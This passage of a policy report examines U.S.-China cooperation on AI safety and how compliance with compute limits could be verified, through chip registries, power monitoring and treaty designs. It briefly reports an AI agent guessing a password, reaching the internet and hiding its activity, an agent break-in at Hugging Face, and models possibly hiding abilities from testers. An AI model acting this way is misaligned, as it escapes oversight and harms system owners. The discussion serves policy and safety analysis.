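Before experts can exchange safety methods, they need to know whether they are worried about the same things. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, most of them from 2023 or later. They took national policies from a database and a Concordia AI report, then added papers by leading companies. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells people at home.

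Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and labelled 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones by the risk or policy they discussed. Two of the researchers separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, then resolved any differences between their judgments by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that nearly all the material agreed, and "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences.

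| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on data and compute, pilot schemes |

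The strong agreement is on uncontroversial subjects. Neither government is likely to oppose reliable systems or consultation with experts.

On more difficult subjects, the two countries often use similar words for different practices. Both want developers to evaluate their models. In American documents, this means testing whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon than it would be with the internet alone. The closest Chinese equivalent, a benchmark from a state think tank, grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content that a model shouldn't produce. A model could refuse every question on that benchmark and still help a skilled chemist who asked in a less obvious way.

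Outside audits are another example. In the American documents, part of an audit's value is the auditor's independence, whereas an Alibaba paper suggests hiring an outsider if a company can't do the work itself. "Registration" also refers to two different systems. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, while China's registry covers services that can influence public opinion, whatever their size.

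Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not show how governments and companies carry out their policies. Their American sample also depends heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They did not calculate how consistently different researchers would label the same passage. Chinese official documents have since covered loss of control and biological weapons much more fully, but few Chinese developers publish tests for either. The overlap is therefore a good guide to what the two sides could discuss, but not to what their companies already do.

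### Which research rivals could do together

Bucknall and colleagues consider the risks of working jointly on four kinds of safety work: verification (ways of checking claims about an AI system), protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) and evaluation. For each, they ask whether joint work would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage.

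| Area | Advancing AI in general | Helping the rival catch up | Exposing other secrets | Allowing sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if both already know what they are checking | Inspectors may see chips and security systems | Someone could hide a flaw in the checking tool |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Small on general subjects | Indirect, through standards that favour one country |
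| Infrastructure | Possible, but probably small | Possible, though both would see it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misused computers or hidden flaws |
| Evaluation | Mainly indirect | Possible through methods that bring out a model's full ability | Serious for hacking, small for bias | Possible if testers get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to work on together. An expert can help design a way to confirm how much compute a company used without learning how to train a better model. A country could use a hidden flaw in a verification tool to cheat while appearing to comply, so they suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

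Evaluation is harder to share because testers try to find out the most a model can do. The instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' scores on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. An evaluator who shared a similar trick for finding software flaws would be showing the other side how to make its models better at hacking.

This seems to conflict with Sheehan's view that methods of testing for dangerous capabilities are among the most valuable things to exchange, but he is mainly weighing benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out. He would also discuss only general approaches if the details proved too risky. For example, the two governments could explain how they decide that a model needs testing, how many attempts they give it and who sees the results, while keeping the test questions and the best prompting methods secret.

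These assessments rest on expert judgement, not trials of joint research. The two papers aren't independent, since Siddiqui is a lead author of both. Siddiqui's employer, the Safe AI Forum, organises unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists and so has an interest in finding that cooperation is possible.

### What to share first

The table below ranks five candidates for exchange by how much both countries would gain and how much sensitive knowledge might leak. The ratings are judgements, and the order could change, for example if serious negotiations on limiting frontier models began.

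| Candidate, most promising first | Shared benefit | Leakage risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | High | Low, if reports leave out unfixed flaws |
| Verification research | High, but only if the two countries negotiate limits | Low, if the work is public |
| Misuse by non-state groups | High | Medium |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | Medium, because users can remove many of them | Low to medium |
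| Methods of evaluating dangerous capabilities | High | High |

Incident data comes first because a developer can learn from an accident without seeing the model that caused it. For example, developers who read that an agent had guessed a password, reached the internet and hidden its activity would know what to look for. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident, so that the two countries could compare their records. A summary written months later could also leave out details that officials would need in an emergency warning.

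Verification research could take years, and neither government would gain much from it until they had made a promise that needed checking. It still ranks second because they would need checking methods they both trusted before they could agree to such a promise, and most of the work can be public.

Xiao calls misuse by non-state groups perhaps the most promising subject for the official dialogue. The two countries could list types of critical infrastructure that need protection, agree on which AI-enabled cyber activities are unacceptable, and work together against fraud. Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, so each has a reason to take part whatever it thinks of the other. But naming a hacking group can reveal how a government is watching it, and the two sides may disagree about who counts as non-state. Anthropic and Beijing, for example, disagree about whether the hackers who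 used Claude Code in 2025 were non-state.

Safeguards for open-weight models matter to the United States because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Users can often remove a model's refusals with a little extra training, so a stronger safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A detailed list of what to leave out would help someone planning an attack, but the general method is already public. Developers can also attack their own model before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking to see what a criminal might achieve. Chinese developers could copy that procedure without seeing any of OpenAI's results.

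American defenders can benefit from Chinese open models too. Xiao writes that an open model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. If so, requiring every open model to refuse questions about hacking could also make it harder to respond to an attack.

Methods of evaluating dangerous capabilities rank last only if the exchange includes test questions and prompting tricks. General advice on running evaluations would rank near the top. Secure computing may eventually let one country test a model without showing its questions to the developer, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers secure infrastructure for evaluations.

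### What unofficial talks have produced

Much of the discussion about what to share has taken place in Track II talks, where experts who don't officially represent their governments can try out ideas without committing anyone to them.

The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their founders were Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings between October 2023 and early June 2026.

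The statements have become more specific. The first called for coordinated action on AI risks. In Beijing in 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Later that year in Venice, they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to require developers to show that their systems would not cross those lines, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains. They also proposed international funds for research on safety and verification, according to Fortune (2024). *Special Edition*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter, reports that the 2025 statement from Shanghai returned to red lines and called for research on systems that are safe by design.

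In London in 2026, the participants warned that within a year people with little technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities now limited to states. They urged governments to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models.

Other talks cover more than safety. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held their eighth dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing. Former officials and experts spoke off the record about semiconductors and other subjects, then issued the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

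These meetings show that leading scientists in both countries can agree on detailed statements about catastrophic risks. They are weaker evidence about the governments, because organisers invite people who already take the risks seriously. Many of the Chinese participants work for state universities, so Beijing probably tolerates their involvement, but that doesn't mean it accepts their proposals.

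It is much harder to show that Track II talks changed policy. The strongest claim is about the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua had discussed AI and national security for five years beforehand, and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says these talks laid the groundwork. They may well have helped officials find wording both presidents could accept. But Brookings is judging its own work, and only China's half of the statement was new. Better evidence would be an early draft from the talks that matched the final text, or an account from a Chinese official who used such a draft.

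Bessent announced his "protocol" on dangerous non-state groups in May 2026, and Tsinghua announced the IDAIS London declaration on the same subject in June. The declaration is therefore unlikely to have given him the idea, though earlier conversations might have.

Track II dialogue probably has more influence over time, by making a subject respectable. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese scientists' involvement in international forums and statements helped establish AI safety as a potential policy priority in China. It describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, as the result of years of work by Chinese policy experts who took part in that international conversation.

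CnAISDA was formed in February 2025, too late to help found the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024. The network's members were then the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and Kenya. China was not among them and does not appear to have joined since. It had no obvious institute to put forward at the time, because several Chinese organisations were doing similar work and none was an official national institute. CnAISDA links such organisations together and has far less testing capacity of its own than the British institute.

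Keeping China out makes it easier for members to discuss sensitive tests. But it keeps Chinese experts from helping to compare results and decide what counts as a dangerous score, so they have less reason to adopt the resulting standards. Beijing is also building its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

Chinese testers are excluded from the network but can still use some of its tools. Members have used Inspect, a free program from Britain's institute for running evaluations, which a laboratory in Shanghai can download too. It is harder for Chinese and American scientists to meet and discuss what the results mean. Xiao says their opportunities have become increasingly limited, and wants meetings in third countries where researchers needn't fear that taking part will make their next visa harder to get.

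## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Two countries can exchange safety methods without trusting each other's promises. A limit on frontier models is riskier, because a government that complied while its rival secretly cheated could fall badly behind. Verification can partly replace trust, since neither government would have to believe the other was sincere if each expected to detect a serious breach in time to respond.

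### How quickly a breach has to come to light

The repeated game described earlier assumed that a country notices cheating within one round. Suppose instead that cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds. The cheat then collects T, the payoff for racing alone, k times before both countries race and get P. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth

T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>)/(1 − δ) + δ<sup>k</sup>P/(1 − δ)

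Keeping the bargain brings R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). Restraint holds if that is at least as much, which simplifies to

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the same invented payoffs (T = 12, R = 10 and P = 4), the right-hand side is 0.25. If a round lasts a month, the bargain holds with a delay of up to 13 months when δ is 0.9, but only up to three months when δ is 0.7.

A government might discount the future by a monthly factor as low as 0.7 if it expected someone to win the AI race for good within a few months. A bigger prize also shortens the longest tolerable delay. If T were 20 instead of 12, that delay would fall from 13 months to four at δ = 0.9. Governments that expect AI to bring lasting dominance therefore need the fastest checks.

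### Checking one rule from start to finish

An agreement could limit any single training run to 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would reach that limit in a little over three months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on work of roughly this size, which it defines as thousands of chips running for several months.

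Companies would first declare every large cluster of AI chips they owned, including its location and use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up a registry of chips and their owners in less than a year. New chips would be fairly easy to include because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips would be harder to include because nobody has kept a central record of them. Chinese companies with smuggled Nvidia chips would also have to admit having them, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty that many in Washington would dislike.

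Inspectors would then confirm that the chips were where their owners said. They could visit a data centre, check the identity of a random sample of the chips on the site's list, and leave cameras to record chips going in or out. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

Chips could also confirm their location remotely. A server in a known place would send a signal, the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less would put the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That could distinguish Shanghai from Singapore but could not identify a particular building. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take two to four years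 to have this method ready, largely because today's chips may not protect their keys well enough against a hostile state.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could re-run small segments of a declared training run and see whether they got the same results. To protect the company's secrets, they would do this in a data centre that both governments trusted, which the two countries would first have to build.

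Inspectors could also check a data centre's electricity use for signs of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for the regular power pattern of chips repeating the steps of training. At sites that claimed to be doing only inference, which means running finished models, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of eight ways of hiding the training evaded the method. It hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, this disguise also required about two to four times as much compute. The method has not yet been shown to work in an operating data centre, and inspectors would still need to know how many chips took part to tell whether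 a run had broken the cap.

A third method is to limit the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer customers' questions, but they could not efficiently train one large model together. Scher and Thiergart thought data centres could do this within a year, using existing equipment and without showing inspectors any code. The slow connections might also rule out some permitted services, such as generating video. Better ways of training over slow connections would weaken the limit.

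Whatever method they used, inspectors would have to account for most of the time the chips were available. A site with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, and a run that reached the cap would use about 2.9 million, or 8 per cent. To rule out one illegal run, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the site's chip time. For a country with a million such chips, the figure would be more than 99 per cent.

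Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because satellite pictures can't reliably distinguish AI data centres from other buildings, and several small sites can increasingly work as one. They think searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. To track chips properly, inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, which Beijing has spent years trying to protect from American pressure.

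Most alarms from monitoring would be false if breaches were rare. Suppose one in 10,000 monitored jobs broke the rule, and a day of power readings correctly flagged 87 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the rest, in line with Kimpson and colleagues' results. Only about 8 per cent of the alarms would be real.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. The other side could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand a more intrusive check, insist that the cluster pause work, and finally impose a partial penalty. A company might also have broken the rule without its government's knowledge. But the government could normally find out before foreign inspectors did, so its failure to report the breach would suggest that it was involved.

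Questions and inspections take time, which counts toward how long the agreement can survive cheating. If it can survive only three months, a meter that raises an alarm within a day is little help when the two governments then argue for four months. The agreement would need deadlines for answering questions and admitting inspectors.

### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six "layers", any one of which could in principle check compliance by itself if fully developed. The estimates in years below come from Scher and Thiergart in November 2024. Baker and colleagues describe readiness only in words.

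| Layer | What exists | What it still needs | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Early versions and small trials | Much stronger security, and perhaps new chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Devices that record data moving between chips | Designs and early research | New hardware and reliable analysis | 2 to 5 years for a related design |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of samples | Simulations and partial methods | Tamper-proof equipment and trusted data centres | 1 to 5 years for re-running |
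| Whistleblower programmes | Well-established practice | Safe contact with inspectors | Available at short notice |
| Interviews with staff | Well-established practice | Agreed limits on questions | Available at short notice |
| National intelligence | Already in use | No agreement needed | Under 1 year for satellite images |

Security features inside chips would give inspectors the clearest view of compliance. They include confidential computing, in which a chip runs only a program that both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. Nvidia and Huawei have developed or announced versions. But researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections, and Intel reported 55 flaws in its own and AMD's technologies in 2024. Each country's inspectors would also have to trust chips designed in the other country. If existing chips proved not secure enough, replacing four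 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both governments can examine simple equipment more easily than an advanced chip. Scher and Thiergart discuss one design that puts an AI chip and a second, secure processor inside a tamper-proof box. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that works at the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The method provides raw evidence of how the centre uses its chips but does not cover undeclared sites.

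Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, need the least new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With a team of 30, it would be 26 per cent. A government could lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. It could also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

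Using several layers makes cheating harder. Three independent layers that each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a breach would together have a 78 per cent chance. The combined chance would be lower if one actor could defeat several layers at once, as a security service that controlled a data centre might do by tampering with the sensors and silencing the staff. Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheat would look for the weakest part of the system. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching misuse at a declared site but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, a government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site.

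Two years after Scher and Thiergart made their estimates, much of the work is still at the research stage. They estimated how long development would take once it was funded, so time alone doesn't bring these methods closer. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, but they acknowledge that most of the methods they survey need years of work. They argue that access can often replace technology. An inspector who can read the code running on a chip doesn't need a sophisticated sensor, though few companies would allow such access.

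*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing some of these tools by using them to enforce American export controls. Video inspections of data centres are already relatively established, while audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers would be new. Enforcement would show which tools work, but if Beijing first encountered them as part of a campaign to keep chips out of China, it would have reason to distrust them later.

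### How growth in compute shortens an agreement

Checks that are adequate when an agreement begins may become inadequate later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI systems but keep installing chips. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it secretly kept working from the start. If it secretly resumed work a year into the pause, it would have more chips and need only 8.6 months. After two years it would need 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' AI systems would look the same throughout the pause, but after two years the leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond.

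Gan then works out whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this. In the main example, the payoffs are R = 2.5, T = 3.2, P = 1 and S = 0.6. Monitoring would produce evidence of a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. If the other country has w months to respond, the chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A cheat whose breach comes to light in time gets 1, and one whose breach doesn't gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

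2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>) + 3.2 × e<sup>−mw</sup>

This requires at least a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time. As the window for responding, w, shrinks, m has to rise. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperation, and monitoring subtracts 27 times m from that gain, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. An m of 0.056 is enough to deter cheating only while w is at least 6.9 months, which it is until month 18.9 of the pause.

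| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| A response takes two months after the breach comes to light | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
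| The country behind has as much compute as the leader | It cannot begin |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matching safety research helps by making the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. An agreement is harder to police when the two countries are nearly equal, because each could overtake the other sooner. American export controls might therefore make an agreement easier to police by keeping China short of compute, but they also give Beijing a reason to reject it.

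The exact dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, which assume, for example, a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. That chance is about 80 per cent in the scenario that Gan uses for the speed of AI progress. With that scenario's risks, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather stay paused than rejoin such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond wouldn't deter the other country.

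A 32 per cent chance of detection may also be enough, in theory, to deter cheating but not to reassure the other side. In the main example, even the highest level of monitoring that both countries would pay for would catch only 49 per cent of breaches that began on the first day, and few American or Chinese leaders would rely on those odds for their country's security.

The general effect in Gan's model is more convincing than the dates, because in every variation where the countries start with some time to respond, that time shrinks as compute grows. An agreement could allow for this by requiring faster inspections each year or by expiring before the time to respond became too short. In the model, halting the growth of compute would keep that time from shrinking at all, but it would also hold back ordinary uses of AI.

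### When inspection reveals too much

Gan's monitoring cost covers money and staff, but inspections can also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens that state's security. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the two sides keep building weapons even when limits would leave both better off. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information that helps monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

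Disclosing the locations of large commercial data centres would reveal little, since many are visible in satellite pictures and their owners often announce them. Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a data centre can't strike back after an attack, while a nuclear force may be able to. If leaders came to think AI would decide which country dominated, they might see a complete list of sites as a list of targets.

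The data inside the chips is much more sensitive, because a rival that obtained a model's weights could copy the model and use it immediately. Baker and colleagues propose sending this data to a sealed system that releases only a short answer, such as whether the model passed a test. If it worked, inspectors could learn more about compliance without learning the company's secrets. This is the best reason to think that an AI agreement could avoid Coe and Vaynman's problem, but the system depends on security that doesn't yet exist.

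A monitoring device inside a data centre could also be used to spy on the site or damage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments use the same simple, public designs, inspect how the devices are made and limit how much data can leave the site. Some suspicion would remain, because neither country could be sure that it had found every hidden function.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy is worst at undeclared sites. To rule out secret training at a military base, inspectors would have to enter at short notice and might see weapons or intelligence work unrelated to the agreement. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to allow this freely. Inspections would therefore work best at declared commercial data centres and worst against secret government projects, the breaches each side would probably fear most.

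Even a moderate fear that monitoring would expose secrets could prevent an agreement. In Gan's main example, no agreement starts if the cost of monitoring rises by about three quarters, from 27 to 47 times m, and a government might easily value its secrets at more than that increase.

Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections anyway. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that already had informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China expect deception from each other, so by this argument they would need the most revealing kind of inspection.

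### Which promises are easiest to check

A cap on very large training runs is the easiest serious limit to check. Breaking it takes thousands of expensive chips, a lot of electricity and usually many people, which leaves much more evidence than breaking other promises would.

| Promise | What a breach would involve | How well outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| No very large training runs | Thousands of chips running for months | Fairly well at declared sites, with better technology |
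| No medium-sized training runs | A few hundred chips running for months | Poorly without inspecting many small sites |
| Safety tests before release | Skipping a test, or testing a different model | Fairly well with secure hardware |
| No research into certain algorithms | Small experiments and private discussions | Poorly |
| No military use of certain models | Running a model inside the armed forces | Poorly |
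| Human control of military decisions | Following a machine's choice during a crisis | Hardly at all |

How hard a cap on training runs is to check depends heavily on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. About 300 H100s could do that many operations in three months, so a secret run could fit into a small part of an ordinary data centre. The proposal would therefore require monitoring at any site with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s.

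Better algorithms would gradually push even a high cap towards that difficult range. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could build a model with that ability using one eighth of the original compute. To stop that at the site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for 99 per cent of its chip time instead of 92 per cent.

A ban on the research itself would be much harder to check, because a few people can develop an idea on a small number of chips, and the result may be a page of code. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and other evidence about what researchers are doing. Those methods might expose a large programme, but a small group could do a lot of work before outsiders found out.

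Military use is also hard to check, because the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, on the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that governments don't want to give up the civilian ones. Many narrow military systems also need too little compute for power meters or chip counts to reveal them.

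Whether a country keeps a promise of human control, such as the one the US and Chinese presidents made about nuclear weapons in 2024, depends on what happens inside its command posts. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret systems either country has. Even then, they could confirm that a person had to press a button, but not that the person would question the machine's advice. Such a promise can still be useful if each government has its own reasons to keep it, but neither can rely on inspections to confirm that the other is complying.

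A cap on training is the easiest rule to check, but it doesn't cover dangers that come from using a model. It would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, for example, only if it had stopped OpenAI from building the underlying model. To control how developers use a finished model, inspectors would need to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre. That can't currently work for most leading Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights.

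## Proposed agreements and the conditions each needs

Proposed agreements between the two governments range from exchanging information on AI safety to stopping frontier training for decades. The more a country would have to give up, the more confident it must be beforehand that the other will keep its side of the agreement.

### Acting in parallel

Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel," which requires very little because each government would make its own AI safer regardless of what the other did and use talks only to share what it had learned. The governments would make no promises to each other, so there would be no agreement to cheat on.

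This approach works well for safeguards that a country would want even if its rival had none. One example is protecting models from theft, because the country that pays for the security gets most of the benefit. The approach works badly for safeguards that would make a country fall behind its rival in AI.

Sheehan admits that parallel action "might well prove insufficient", depending on where the technology goes, and says that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They could do that only if verification tools were ready, and most ways of verifying a limit on training still need years of development. The two countries could start developing these tools now without promising to use them. This would fit Sheehan's approach and leave both countries better prepared if parallel action failed.

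### Red lines and shared tests

A red line is an agreed limit on an AI system's capabilities. Scientists from both countries proposed several in Beijing in 2024, including one against AI that copies itself without human approval. China's draft export rules also single out AI that copies itself, so Chinese ministries are aware of the idea.

To turn a phrase like "copies itself" into an agreement, the governments would have to settle on a test, a threshold score, and what the developer must do if a model reaches it. The number of attempts allowed could also change the result. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries. If that reflects its true success rate, a test that allowed one try would miss this ability nine times out of ten. For a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, testers need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

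Tests also come late. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prefer to limit AI by its abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. A model that fails a test already exists, so someone may steal or publish its weights. Developers could reduce this risk by testing at intervals during training and stopping at a warning level set below the limit. This would catch abilities that grow gradually, but perhaps not ones that appear suddenly or that a model hides from its testers.

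An agreement on red lines could start with a single test. It would last only as long as each government stopped any of its own companies that failed the test.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' own draft agreement limits training instead. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which for legal purposes they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The rules depend on how many computing operations a developer uses:

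| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> | No report or approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer shows its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors both have to approve |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> to retrain a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

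These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its V3 model, and one of the thresholds in China's draft export rules is a hundred times higher than the threshold for MIRI's ban.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) to declared sites that inspectors could reach quickly. It would update its chip register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so one small hidden cluster could not do much.

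Better algorithms would change that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. After five years at that rate, 16 H100s could do what takes nearly 3,900 today. They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and allow medium-sized training runs only with approved techniques. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

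The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only by consensus, so neither could impose a rule on the other. Either could also block a tighter limit, even when better algorithms had made one necessary. In an emergency, the head of the council's technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

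Other countries would have to join as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Taiwan's chip factories make it essential to any agreement, but Beijing would object to Taiwan signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the approach used for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an arrangement with Washington.

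Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting the offender's AI projects. Keeping the chips in known places would make them easier to shut down. The two countries would build up to this agreement by starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as political support grew.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt, and that the one they propose would mean giving up the American lead. Its length may be an even bigger obstacle, because they think it might have to last decades, and every American president and Chinese leader in that time would have to keep to it. They reply that nobody knows how long making superintelligence safe will take, and that governments prepared for a long halt could still end it early.

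### Plan A and A Narrow Path

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks a complete halt could easily collapse within a decade or so. Its *AI 2040* sets out an alternative called Plan A, which the group describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries advance slowly.

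In the scenario, the two countries declare their computing power, pause training while they negotiate, and then resume at an agreed pace. Companies publish their research methods but keep their best models' weights secret. AI matches the top human experts by the mid-2030s and stays there while people and AI systems work on safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the checks in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The forecasters expect inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculate that a government using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander says the monitoring equipment is one to two years away, which is near the optimistic end of other estimates.

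Both countries would keep building data centres, so if the deal broke down they could race much faster than before. To prevent this, each would be able to destroy the other's new computing power. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival's forces could quickly reach them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that each country might hold switches that turn off the other's chips.

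Tom Davidson doubts this would work. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that computing power in the scenario grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

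Davidson's biggest worry is that a country would not carry out its threat if its rival cheated. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Under Plan A, if the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own, and the Americans might already have copied their best model elsewhere. Davidson would rather stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly, although he accepts that models that improve through more computing power may be easier to make safe.

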